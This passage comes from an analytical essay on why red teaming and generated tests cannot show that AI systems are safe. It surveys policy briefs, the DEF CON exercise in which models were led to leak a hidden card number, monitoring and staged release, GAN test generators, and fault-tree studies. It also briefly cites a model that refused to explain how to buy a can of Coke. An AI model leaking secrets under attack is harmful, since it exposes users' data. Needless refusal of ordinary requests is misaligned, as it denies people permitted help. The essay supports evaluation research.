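One example is enough to show that a system can fail, but showing that it never fails means ruling out failure in every situation it could meet. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{80}$ possible messages of 20 words. Most are gibberish, but the meaningful ones are still far too many to try, even for an automated adversary. A program sending a chatbot a million messages a second would get through only about $3\times10^{13}$ in a year. A mathematical proof can cover a range of inputs at once, but somebody has to define the range first, which is why the certified digit classifiers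 still failed on newly generated digits.

This much is true of any test. Nobody has flown an aircraft in every possible wind or given a drug to every possible patient, yet regulators approve aircraft and drugs. Sceptics therefore need a stronger claim, that a clean result is weak evidence. How weak it is depends on the chance $d$ that the search would have found a serious failure if there was one. Suppose an engineer starts out thinking it as likely as not that the system has a serious failure. After a search that finds nothing, the probability is

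$$\frac{0.5\,(1-d)}{0.5\,(1-d)+0.5}=\frac{1-d}{2-d}.$$

If a search that detects such failures 90% of the time finds nothing, the probability of one falls from 50% to about 9%. If the detection rate is 13%, as it was for a single one of Anthropic's investigator agents looking for a planted flaw, the probability falls only to about 47%. In both cases, the testers would report that they found no serious failure. Nobody knows the detection rate $d$ for most real exercises, so I think the argument holds in this stronger form for both people and programs.

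CSET also complains that when a company promises to red-team a model for safety, people often think the model will be safe afterwards, although the company has promised to look for failures. CSET suggests attacking each model with and without its safeguards to see what they contribute. Testers could also measure how much the wording of a successful attack has to change from one version of a model to the next. Such comparisons might show that one exercise was more thorough than another, though CSET concedes that they would not guarantee safety.

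### The organiser's blind spots

*AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a 2023 policy brief by Friedler, Singh and colleagues, published by the research institute Data & Society, describes what researchers saw at the DEF CON exercise that August. The organisers had fixed the challenges in advance, which the researchers thought ruled out finding any "unknown unknowns". Some participants thought this disqualified the event as red teaming. One challenge was to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number, and over 1,000 of the more than 2,000 submissions succeeded. The developers learned how easily their models leaked a secret, but the organisers had already anticipated that kind of leak.

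"Ruled out" is a little strong, because a participant could still find a new way to cause a listed harm. A fixed list also has an advantage, since Friedler and colleagues point out that red teaming works best when everyone can agree that the team has found a flaw. People agree much more easily about a leaked card number than about an unfair answer. Organisers who want undisputed results will therefore narrow the scope. If they want surprises instead, they must expect arguments about whether a surprise counts as a failure.

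The brief recommends opening the process to outsiders, who may notice what insiders miss, but that may not be enough. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six exercises and found that broad instructions didn't always produce variety. Some testers with little time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to provoke. None of the six gave a crowd of outsiders both open instructions and plenty of time, so they don't show how well that combination would work.

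Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red teaming began as a way of questioning a plan, but that AI companies mostly use it to look for faults in a model they have already built. They divide a system's life into seven stages, from inception to retirement, and want a red team to question each one. At the start, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI and what the system must never be allowed to do. Before deployment, it would ask what level of demand could set off a chain of failures. For a robotaxi service, this would include demand on the remote assistants.

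The problem extends to company policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published safety policies, gave the chip maker NVIDIA 10% for how it uses red-team findings. NVIDIA's policy let a finding add a risk missing from the analysis, but only if the company had specified that risk beforehand. The assessment recommended open-ended red teaming and reassessing related risks whenever a team discovers something new.

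An automated adversary is less able than a person to go outside its scope. WOGAN generates roads, so its output could never have included a fire hose, while a human tester with the same assignment might at least have mentioned one.

This is a good argument against narrow exercises, but a much weaker one against red teaming itself, which Majumdar and colleagues want to see more of and begun earlier. The experts who examined the uncrewed aircraft had a wide scope, and they found much that earlier reviews had missed. Still, somebody has to choose the wider scope too, and may leave something out. Majumdar and colleagues don't report a trial of the framework they propose, so it's unclear how many more failures a seven-stage exercise would find. They acknowledge that it would be hard to coordinate and that methods from computer security may not transfer to AI.

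### Many practices under one name

Feffer and colleagues studied six cases of red teaming: Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the DEF CON event. They also surveyed 104 papers and read the comments that companies, academics and others had sent to NIST, the US standards agency. They found no agreement on what red teaming is for, who should do it, what access testers need or what happens to the findings.

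All six exercises uncovered harmful or risky behaviour, but none led a developer to withhold its model. Reports on only three of them included examples of that behaviour. Anthropic published every attack from its 2022 exercise with crowdworkers, but no organiser disclosed the full cost. Reports often said so little about repairs that outsiders couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed the problem. Feffer and colleagues conclude that offering red teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater", a show of protection that mainly reassures people.

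The papers varied just as much. In 20 of them people did the testing by hand, in 42 an AI model helped to write tests or find errors, in 14 a program modified a prompt until something went wrong, and in 28 the researchers attacked a particular part of a system. Feffer and colleagues also sorted the papers by whether people agree on the harm in question. Nearly everyone agrees that a chatbot shouldn't leak private data, but definitions of hate speech differ. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with disputed harms and 19 only with agreed ones. Two teams can therefore test the same model for the same named harm and reach opposite verdicts because they define it differently. Attempts to prevent disputed harms can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Feffer and colleagues cite research in which a model refused to explain how to buy a can of Coke.

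The lack of a cancelled release is not strong evidence that red teaming is theatre, since a developer may reasonably repair a model instead, and OpenAI did restrict its Voice Engine after small-scale testing. The evidence also covers only six cases, all from 2023 or earlier. Companies may do careful work that they don't publish, as Feffer and colleagues acknowledge, but customers can't rely on work that nobody outside the company can check.

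More recent work includes many proposals for making red teaming consistent, but little sign of consistency in practice. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) covers 228 published red-teaming efforts, 190 of them automated. Some teams published their full instructions, others withheld them to prevent misuse, and some reports mentioned red teaming without describing the instructions. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), many companies still test in private and publish a summary too brief for anyone to repeat the tests. Their testers also tend to stop once a model produces something harmful. They rarely check what a person could have done with an ordinary web search, so readers can't tell how much danger the model added.

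*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) finds similar gaps in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a product and its tests. The cards have no common structure, and most focus on the model, leaving out other parts of the system such as access controls and logging.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) gives general requirements and guidance for testing AI systems. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, which deals with red teaming, became a project in April 2025, and the German standards institute still listed it as planned in May 2026. Meanwhile, researchers have drafted their own forms for documenting red teaming. The form in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) covers when red teaming took place, whether the testers came from inside or outside the company, how many there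 were and what methods they used.

A shared form for test reports would make exercises easier to compare. But *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes one, warns that developers may present a complete form as evidence of a good test, though it would show only that the form was filled in properly. Common methods also have a drawback, because red teams that all followed the same procedure would all miss whatever it left out. The variety that Feffer and colleagues describe is therefore a better argument for uniform reporting than for uniform testing.

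### After the test

A red team examines one version of a system at one time. The developer may then change the model, its safeguards or the tools connected to it, and the system's surroundings will change even if the developer does nothing. Even a thorough and fair test of Waymo's confirmation procedure in the company's early days could have revealed very little about a large fleet in a blackout.

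In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022), Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, argues that good performance in a test does not guarantee good performance in later, unanticipated situations. Organisations already face this problem with junior officials and soldiers, whose minds are opaque and who change with experience. They train and examine a recruit, but they don't treat the examination as final. The recruit starts with limited authority under supervision, and superiors widen or withdraw that authority according to the recruit's record. Danzig proposes controlling intelligent machines in the same way, by reviewing them continuously instead of certifying them once.

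A record of good service is also historical data, and it may contain nothing about the new context in which a promotion puts a system. For example, a supervisor following Danzig's advice might well have rewarded Waymo's long driverless record with the larger fleet that later overwhelmed its remote assistants.

Software also differs from officials in ways that weaken the comparison. Clerks make different mistakes on different days, but a hundred cars with the same software may all stop at once. An update can change every copy overnight, and it isn't obvious how much of the old version's record should count towards the new one's. Danzig recognises that machines will be harder to supervise because they are spreading so fast. Armies and civil services had centuries to develop their controls. He also expects regulation to arrive mostly after some public trauma, as it did for financial markets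 after the crashes of 1929 and 2008.

The argument is against citing a single test for years, not against testing a system again after each important change. CSET and the Pentagon's guidebook both recommend regular exercises, though repeating a test costs money every time.

### What the sceptics would have instead

Most sceptics would keep red teaming and add other measures. Friedler and colleagues want outside audits, public consultation and assessments of a system's likely effects on people. The measures most directly relevant to unanticipated contexts are those applied while the system is in use.

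One other approach is *staged release*, in which a developer offers a product to a small group first. CSET compares it to the beta testing of ordinary software and expects it to show how people actually use a model. Suppose a robotaxi has a dangerous failure on one ride in 100,000. A pilot service with 1,000 rides a day will encounter it about once in 100 days, while a service with 38,000 a day, roughly Waymo's average in 2025, will encounter it every two or three days. On average, both services give the same number of rides before the first failure, so the pilot doesn't prevent that failure, but it reduces the number that follow before a repair. If the repair takes 30 days, the full service can expect about eleven more failures in that time and the pilot fewer than one. Staged release also slows the launch, and the early passengers carry most of the risk. A pilot can also miss failures that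 appear only at scale, since 50 cars can't produce a queue of several hundred requests.

*Monitoring* means watching a system in use for signs of trouble. It can catch a gradual decline that no test before release could have shown. Majumdar and colleagues say many organisations track basic technical figures but not slow changes in the quality or safety of the output. They also warn of alert fatigue, in which staff stop paying attention because most alarms are false. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, ten of which go seriously wrong. A monitor that flags all ten, and also one in 1,000 of the harmless conversations, will raise about 1,010 alarms. Someone who reads 100 of them will find one real failure on average. Engineers also have to decide what to monitor, and Waymo added its alarm for confirmation requests only after the blackout.

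*Incident reporting* lets one developer learn from another's failure. Majumdar and colleagues favour a coordination centre modelled on those in computer security. It would receive reports in a standard form and send them to subscribers of the relevant label, such as a model's name. Researchers who looked for flaws in good faith would have legal protection. The centre could spread news of a failure quickly, but only after someone had encountered it, and a published report may also help attackers. Reporting doesn't guarantee a repair. Feffer and colleagues found that most of the weaknesses researchers had reported to AI companies persisted. In one exception, OpenAI made ChatGPT's training data harder to extract, but only after the researchers published their paper, 90 days after telling the company.

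The remaining measure is to restrict where a system may operate or what it may do. CSET suggests writing a short list of things a model can do instead of a long list of things it can't, and having red teams check the boundary. A restriction can prevent harm without anyone predicting the particular failure. For example, a limit on the number of cars per remote assistant would have shortened the queue in San Francisco whether the cause was a blackout, a marathon or a software fault. But the company would have had to run fewer cars or pay more assistants even on ordinary days. Someone would also have had to foresee that the number of assistants mattered, which requires the imagination that red teams are supposed to supply.

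Of the four, only restrictions reliably take effect before the first failure in use. Relying on the other three may be acceptable when a failure means a late taxi or a rude answer, but not for the failures that concerned Christiano, where even one is too many and a supervisor cannot wait for one to appear in the record.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of red teaming can accept nearly all of this and reply that they never offered red teaming as proof of safety. Finding a failure before release gives the developer a chance to repair it, which is useful however many other failures remain. A doctor who removes one tumour has helped the patient even if there may be others. Feffer and colleagues provide some of the best support for this reply, since red teaming in all six of their cases revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

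The reply works if the developer makes the repair and doesn't take greater risks because of the exercise. Suppose a product has two equally harmful failures and a red team finds one. Repairing it halves the expected harm per user. If the company then feels confident enough to triple the number of users, total expected harm rises by half. The critics have shown that companies use red teaming to reassure people, but they haven't measured how often it leads a company to release a product sooner or more widely. Without that evidence, the possibility of false reassurance is a poor reason to stop red teaming, though it is a reason to change how companies describe it.

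Reports could easily name the important risks that a team knowingly left untested, as Feffer and colleagues suggest. Readers would then be less likely to assume that a test for offensive language covered every risk. But a report could not name risks in contexts that nobody on the team had thought of.

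## Can a generator trained on past data produce a new situation?

Developers use generators because their records lack rare situations. In *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification*, Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues (2025) reviewed 110 studies on "corner cases", the unexpected events that automated vehicles handle badly. They say that collecting data on real roads is risky, slow and expensive, and still doesn't cover the rare situations that matter most. But many generators are trained to imitate the same kind of records, so it isn't obvious how they could produce situations that those records lack.

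The objection follows from the earlier formula for the best possible discriminator, $D^*(x)$. If a situation $x$ never occurs in the source of the training data, $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ is zero and so is $D^*(x)$, however plausible the situation would look to a person. If the training data were street footage from before rental scooters, the discriminator would give a rental scooter a score of zero, the same as a car with square wheels, and training would push the generator away from both. The reward for realism therefore excludes nonsense from the tests, but also the unprecedented situations the tester wanted.

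Defenders can reply that real discriminators instead learn from a finite number of examples and classify anything new by the features it shares with those examples. A picture of a cyclist in snow may pass as real even if every cyclist in the records rode in sunshine, because the snow and the cyclist both look right. If the records show 20 kinds of road user, 10 kinds of weather and 50 street layouts, there are 10,000 possible combinations. A generator trained on only 2,000 of them may still learn enough to produce many of the other 8,000.

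Many failures do come from combinations of this kind. For example, the English sentence from which Google Translate dropped a verb contained only common words. The reply therefore applies to many failures, but whether it applies to a particular one depends on what is new about the situation.

### Combinations, elements and uses

The easiest kind of new situation for a generator to produce is a new combination of familiar elements, provided that one set of records contains them all. In the December blackout, the elements were spread across camera footage, the remote-assistance desk's logs and the fleet's operating records, so a GAN trained on the footage alone could not have produced the queue of requests.

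An engineer could instead train a generator on records of the whole service, each giving the number of cars, the requests per minute and the average wait. But if requests had never exceeded 60 a minute and the assistants had always kept up, every recorded wait would be short, and the generator would have no example of a growing queue. It might pair 80 requests a minute with a ten-second wait, which looks normal but is wrong if the surge lasts. A few lines of code that add arriving requests and subtract answered ones would get the wait right, because they encode how a queue grows.

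Whether something counts as a new element depends on how the generator describes the world. Someone riding an electric scooter would be new to a generator trained on street pictures that contained no scooters. The generator could perhaps blend a pedestrian with a cyclist, but the discriminator might well reject the result. A simpler driving simulator might represent each road user as a box with a size and a speed. It can already produce a scooter rider, as a box the size of a pedestrian that moves as fast as a bicycle. Years before anyone rents out a scooter, a search could find that the car's planning software misjudges such a box. It could not find that the camera software fails to recognise the rider, because the boxes have no appearance.

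A program that generates only scenes can't produce a new use, because the use can change while the scene stays the same. A smoky street full of slow traffic looks the same whether the passengers are tourists or people escaping a wildfire, but a car that pulls over and waits for advice has behaved acceptably in the first case and dangerously in the second. Someone has to rewrite the failure term in the search objective before the program can search for failed evacuations. It can then find many ways for an evacuation to go wrong, but a person has already identified the unanticipated use.

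### What GANs leave out

A GAN may not even reproduce every kind of situation in its training data, a problem called *mode collapse*. A mode here is a cluster of similar examples, such as pictures with fences in them, and is unrelated to a failure mode.

*On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) lists several proposed causes. One is that a discriminator of limited size cannot always detect that something is missing. Another involves the *reverse KL divergence*, a measure of how far the generator's output differs from the data:

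$$\mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})=\sum_x p_g(x)\log\frac{p_g(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)}.$$

Suppose that 1% of the records show fences, and a generator never makes a fence but otherwise matches the data. Its penalty is $\log(1/0.99)$, about 0.01. If 1% of a second generator's output shows a kind of scene that is absent from the records, its penalty is infinite, because $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ is zero for that scene. This measure therefore penalises inventing scenes far more than leaving them out. GAN training doesn't minimise exactly this quantity, but researchers have linked a common version of the training to it.

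It is hard to count what a GAN can make, because nobody can look through hundreds of thousands of pictures for repeats. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimated the number from samples of a few hundred. They used the birthday paradox, the fact that in a group of only 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. If a generator can make $N$ different pictures, all equally likely, the chance that a sample of $s$ pictures contains a duplicate is roughly

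$$1-e^{-s^2/2N}.$$

If a generator can make $N$ different pictures, a sample of $s$ pictures is likely to contain duplicates once $s$ approaches the square root of $N$. A tester who often finds duplicates in samples of size $s$ can therefore conclude that the generator makes at most about $s^2$ different pictures.

Arora and Zhang had a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs in each sample, then checked them by eye for near-duplicates. They tested GANs trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. For two of the GANs, a sample of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. Since $400^2$ is 160,000, these GANs made fewer different faces than the training set contained. The formula gives a still lower figure, about 115,000, if the chance of a duplicate is exactly one half. A third design, ALI, needed samples of 1,000 to produce duplicates that often, which allows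 up to a million different faces, five times the size of the training set but still far below the number one could imagine.

Variety can also differ greatly within one GAN. Arora and Zhang trained another GAN on small pictures of ten kinds of object, and duplicates became likely in a sample of 500 aeroplanes but only 50 cars. By the same rule, it could make up to 250,000 different pictures of aeroplanes but only up to about 2,500 of cars, although the data set has 6,000 of each. A tester who looked only at the aeroplanes would greatly overestimate the variety of the GAN's other pictures.

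Arora and Zhang found that the duplicates were not copies of training pictures, since even the closest photograph in the training data was clearly different. These GANs could therefore make new pictures, as their defenders claim, but in some cases surprisingly few.

The test can mislead if some pictures are much more likely than others. A generator that made one face 10% of the time would soon repeat it, even if the rest of its output never repeated. Arora and Zhang answer that such an imbalance would be a fault in the GAN. It would be a minor fault for a tester, though, because the tester could discard the repeats.

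Mode collapse is common in GANs but not inevitable. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) reports about 60,000 different faces from a training set of 20,000. *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training* (2020) found that removing the randomness from training prevented most of it.

The birthday test estimates how many different pictures a GAN can make but doesn't identify what is missing from them. To find out, *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) used a network that labels each pixel of a picture as one of 336 kinds of object. It compared the area that each kind of object covered in 10,000 real pictures and 10,000 generated ones. When the GAN was trained on photographs of churches, people, cars and fences covered less area in its pictures than in the real ones.

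They then took real photographs of people and fences and searched for the closest picture to each that the later layers of the GAN could make. The whole GAN cannot make anything that those layers cannot make. Large human figures were missing altogether from the resulting pictures, rather than blurred or distorted.

A judge who checked the pictures for realism one at a time would probably accept them, since a church with nobody outside it isn't strange. The omission shows up only when many pictures are compared with the data. A street-scene generator with the same fault would produce convincing streets with too few pedestrians, and the tests would underrepresent the people a car is most likely to injure.

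Bau and colleagues also compared three GANs trained on photographs of bedrooms by measuring the distance between the generated and the real objects. The distance was 428 for the worst, 85 for the second and 23 for the best, StyleGAN, which still made too few doors, wardrobes and people. Generators have improved a good deal since 2019, so these figures don't show how much a current one leaves out, but they are a reason for developers to measure this before relying on one.

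### New but invalid

A search can also stray too far from the training data and produce nonsense. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) examined five programs that make tests that image classifiers fail. Each program started from pictures of a known kind, such as a handwritten 5, a house number 5 or a pizza, and altered them until the classifier changed its answer. The researchers then asked 220 online workers what the altered pictures showed.

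To be a useful test, a picture must still belong to the classifier's domain and keep its label. A house number must still be recognisable as one, and a 5 must still be a 5. If the program has turned the 5 into a 6, a classifier that labels it "6" is correct.

The second condition, that a picture keep its label, was harder to meet than the first. For house numbers, only 38% of the valid pictures kept their label on average. One program, Sinvad, searches the latent space of a generative model. People recognised 90% of its pictures as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. Sinvad would have counted all of them as successes because the classifier's output had changed each time. Another program, which alters the inner layers of a GAN, did much better on photographs. All 20 of its pizza pictures were valid and still looked like pizzas to the workers, although 20 is a small sample.

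Riccio and Tonella also tried to replace the workers with automated validators that used a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), a network that compresses a picture into a latent list and then reconstructs it. A VAE reconstructs pictures like its training data well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a validator can reject any picture that the VAE reconstructs badly. The validators accepted 84% of the generated pictures and agreed with people 78% of the time.

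The validators accepted all of Sinvad's pizzas because they checked small visual details, which did resemble the training data. People accepted only 60% and saw the others as meaningless jumbles. The validators rejected nearly all the house numbers made by DeepJanus, a program that edits the outline of a digit and here produced black and white pictures. People recognised 61% of these as house numbers. Few of DeepJanus's pictures kept their label, so most were poor tests anyway. Still, the validators rejected valid pictures because they looked unlike past data, as critics of GANs expect a realism check to do.

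### Raising and lowering the realism weight

A tester can try to balance the two errors by changing $\lambda$, the weight given to realism in the search objective. In the earlier search for a stop sign that the system reads as a speed limit, $\lambda$ was 1 and the search moved to candidate A. The table shows the objective at three values of $\lambda$, using the same invented numbers. The search selects the candidate with the lowest value in each row.

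| $\lambda$ | Start | Candidate A | Candidate B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.67 | Moves to B, which hardly looks like a stop sign |
| 1 | 2.32 | 1.25 | 2.12 | Moves to A, which is closer to a failure and still looks like a stop sign |
| 100 | 4.32 | 6.33 | 161.45 | Stays at the start and finds no failure |

Any weight between about 0.45 and 35 leads to A, so the tester doesn't need to set it precisely in this example. But no weight can separate nonsense from a valid sign of a new design. The realism term comes from a classifier trained on old signs, which might give a stop sign in an unfamiliar script a probability of 0.20, the same as it gives B. Both pictures then have the same realism term at every value of $\lambda$. A weight low enough to admit the new sign also admits the nonsense, so someone has to look at the pictures to tell them apart.

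Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, measured the effect of a similar control called *truncation*. It moves each latent list $w$ towards the average list $\bar w$:

$$w'=\bar w+\psi\,(w-\bar w).$$

At $\psi=1$ the list stays the same, and at $\psi=0.6$ it moves 40% of the way to the average. Lists closer to the average produce pictures that look more realistic and more alike. For each setting, the researchers collected 25 candidate failures and had people judge whether each was valid. The diversity score is the average visual difference between pairs of valid pictures.

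| Pictures | $\psi$ | Valid | Diversity | Valid failures per 100 starting lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1 | 44% | 0.194 | 2.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.6 | 80% | 0.152 | 4.4 |
| Small colour photographs | 1 | 52% | 0.424 | 4.7 |
| Small colour photographs | 0.6 | 68% | 0.383 | 10.7 |

Moving towards the average roughly doubled the number of valid failures but reduced variety. A team that judged its tools by the number of valid failures would choose the stronger truncation, but someone looking for unanticipated contexts might do better with fewer, more varied failures.

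Merabishvili and colleagues partly avoided this drawback by lowering $\psi$ only as far as each starting list required. On digits, 60% of the resulting pictures were valid, and they were more varied than those made without truncation. The adjustment brought no improvement on the colour photographs. Each diversity score is based on only 11 to 20 pictures, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

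Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, studied another control, the size of the steps that a search takes through the latent space. They ran the same search on VAEs, GANs and diffusion models, starting from 100 latent lists each time, and 364 people judged the results. The table shows the number of usable tests, which are failures that people found valid and that kept their label. The first number in each cell is for small steps and the second is for steps ten times as large.

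| Pictures | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2 / 36 | 5 / 42 | 6 / 12 |
| House numbers | 7 / 8 | 5 / 15 | 15 / 4 |
| Small colour photographs | 5 / 4 | 4 / 5 | 29 / 37 |
| Teddy bears | 9 / 9 | 23 / 23 | 39 / 46 |
| Pizzas | 21 / 15 | 36 / 44 | 65 / 63 |

With the diffusion model on house numbers, larger steps raised the number of failures from 66 to 95 but reduced the number of usable ones from 15 to 4. Elsewhere, larger steps often helped, and Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that they generally harm validity or change labels.

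Critics of generators should take this result seriously, since searching with larger steps did not always produce more invalid tests. But after each step, the program forced every number in the latent list back into the range observed in training, because preliminary experiments had convinced the researchers that tests would otherwise be invalid. The results suggest that small steps miss many failures within that range, and they do not show what a search would find beyond it.

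### What a simulator can represent

A search in a simulator doesn't need a discriminator or records, so the objection about imitation may not apply to it. It is limited to the things its programmers included, just as WOGAN's road descriptions couldn't represent a fire hose. Adding a hose to a simulator may take an afternoon, but somebody has to think of it first and decide, for example, whether it rolls under a tyre and whether a firefighter steps into the road to protect it.

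One way to extend the list is to work from past failures. In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) used crash reports that companies file with the US road-safety regulator. They grouped similar crashes into 20 clusters based on road type, the movements of the two vehicles and whether there were roadworks. For each cluster, a language model rewrote a crash description to suit the simulator and turned it into settings such as speeds and distances. If the simulated car avoided a collision, the model adjusted the settings once to bring the vehicles closer together.

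Most of the crash records never reached the simulator. Of 2,295 crashes, 1,911 had a readable description. From these, Parashar and Fan kept only the 235 in which both vehicles were going straight, turning left or turning right, because these movements were easy to reproduce. This step excluded 1,676 real, recorded crashes involving other movements, such as reversing.

The 235 crashes covered 14 of the 25 combinations of road type, movement and roadworks that Parashar and Fan counted as possible. One combination, two vehicles going straight at a junction without roadworks, accounted for 104 of the crashes. A program could easily have generated the 11 missing combinations, since all their elements were available. But the clusters came only from combinations that had already led to a crash, so they left out these 11.

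The method did bring out rare cases. Only nine of the 235 crashes involved roadworks, but three of the 20 clusters did. The car under test, which followed a simple rule for keeping its distance, often hit the traffic cones. All four scenarios that ended in a collision before any adjustment contained roadworks. In one of them, the language model had added the roadworks by mistake, as the crash reports had not mentioned any. This error seems to have exposed the same weakness in a setting where the records gave no reason to look for it.

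Tests built from crash reports are easier to defend as valid because something similar has already happened. But they can be built only after the first failure, and they include only what the regulator counts as a crash. A robotaxi that stands at a dark junction for ten minutes without hitting anything doesn't count, so most of the stops in December would be missing from such a collection even now.

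### Larger pretrained generators

Parashar and Fan suggest that a language model could make up descriptions of failures where no real ones exist, but they leave this for future work. Such a model has learned from far more than one company's records. Waymo makes a similar claim about its world model. If a generator is limited by narrow training data, training it on much broader data might solve the problem.

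The comparison by Maryam and colleagues gives some support to this idea. They used Stable Diffusion, which had already been trained on a large general collection of pictures, while their GANs and VAEs were trained only on the classifier's own training set. With large steps on small colour photographs, Stable Diffusion produced 37 usable tests and the GAN produced 5. But on handwritten digits the GAN produced 42 and Stable Diffusion 12, perhaps because Stable Diffusion had been trained mostly on colour pictures. The two models also differ in design, so the earlier training may not explain the difference in results. And the experiment counted misread pictures rather than new situations, and a misread picture can show a familiar object such as a teddy bear.

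The argument for pretrained models is stronger because, like a good red team, they can supply knowledge that is common elsewhere but new to the developer. A model trained on the public internet can draw on descriptions of marathons, fire hoses and evacuation plans that no vehicle log contains. A language model can also combine details that are recorded separately, such as a dark traffic signal, a busy help desk and a large fleet. It can describe a new use, such as a robotaxi service that a city depends on during a wildfire, which a generator of street scenes cannot do.

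A wider collection of data, however, still comes from the past. Song and colleagues' survey of generative AI for testing driving systems lists poor performance on underrepresented kinds of data as a common limitation. If the wider collection contains a context, the generator can produce it, but the chance may be very small. Suppose a language model mentions overloaded remote assistants in one of every 10,000 scenarios it writes. A developer who asks for 10,000 scenarios has about a 63% chance of getting at least one that mentions them, and then has to notice it among the rest. Even then, the developer can't run the scenario if the only available simulator represents a single car.

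Pretrained generators therefore help a developer find situations that the developer may not have considered but that other people have recorded or described. This can be very useful, because many failures that surprise a developer would not have surprised everyone. The generators help little with contexts that nobody has recorded or described, unless those contexts combine things that people have.

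Researchers could directly test how far the boundary moves by taking a generator whose training ended before a known surprise and counting how often it produces that surprise unprompted. None of the experiments above did this. For example, a language model whose training data ended in the summer of 2025 could list ways a robotaxi service might fail, and a researcher could count how often an overload of the remote assistants appears. The person writing the request should not know about the blackout, because the wording may otherwise hint at it.

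## Do human teams imagine the failures that later happen?

After an accident, people can usually explain why somebody should have seen it coming. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*, and it makes most stories about foresight weak evidence for red teams. Experiments offer better evidence, because researchers can remove something from a list of possible failures and see whether anyone notices. Industries that have kept written hazard analyses for decades also offer better evidence, because researchers can compare those analyses with the accidents that followed.

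### A car that won't start

Engineers draw a *fault tree* to work out how a failure could happen. The failure goes at the top, its main causes branch off below, and each cause branches again into more specific ones. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied how a tree's layout affects people's judgement of it, using the familiar example of a car that fails to start.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe the procedure in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). College students estimated how many of every 100 delays each branch of the tree accounted for. One group saw a tree with six main branches, and two smaller groups saw trees with three of those branches removed. Every tree also had a line for "all other problems", and the instructions warned that the listed branches probably didn't cover every possibility. Students who noticed what was missing should have added its share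 to "all other problems".

| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29 students) | Second pruned tree (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | removed | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1 | removed | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
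| Correct value for "all other problems", judging by the full tree | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

The first pruned tree left out branches that accounted for 39 of every 100 delays, but "all other problems" gained only about six. The second left out branches that accounted for 53, and "all other problems" gained about 15. The students assigned 16% and 28% of the missing share to that category and spread the rest over the branches they could see. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. An incomplete list of hazards can therefore make a system look safer than a complete one would.

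The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience. The 16 mechanics who saw the first pruned tree put "all other problems" at 21.5, when it should have been 44.1. They restored about 41% of the missing share, compared with only 16% for students on the same tree, so Slovic and colleagues seem a little harsh in calling the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. Experience seems to have helped somewhat, though the difference may be partly chance, since the comparison group had only 13 mechanics.

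Psychologists have since argued about the cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may fail to think of causes that the tree doesn't show. They may be unsure where a cause belongs, so that a corroded cable ends up under "battery" instead of "starting system". Or they may trust an official-looking tree to be nearly complete. Russo and Kolzow separated these explanations by observing how people came up with causes and sorted them, and by varying the credibility of the tree's supposed source. Failure to think of causes was a broad problem, and confusion about categories added to it, but trust in the tree explained none of the effect.

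*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) offers another explanation, which is that people seem to begin by giving every category an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know. An equal share is about 14% with seven categories and 25% with four, so a shorter list raises every remaining estimate even if nobody has forgotten anything. Across five studies, the bias was smaller among people who knew the subject better, although leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. Failure to think of causes and confusion about categories could not fully explain the bias.

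The disagreement matters to anyone running a red team, because testers who forget hazards missing from a list need help thinking of them, while testers who know about those hazards but estimate their likelihood too low need help deciding what to test first. The students in the fault-tree experiment gave estimates, whereas a red team has to produce ideas and can try them out. Still, a developer who gives testers a list of harms ending in "other" puts them in much the same position as the students.

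Experts can also be too sure of their estimates. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay under it gave way. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none of the seven ranges did. If each range really had a 50% chance and the engineers' errors were independent, all seven would miss only once in 128 times, though engineers with the same training may well have made the same mistake.

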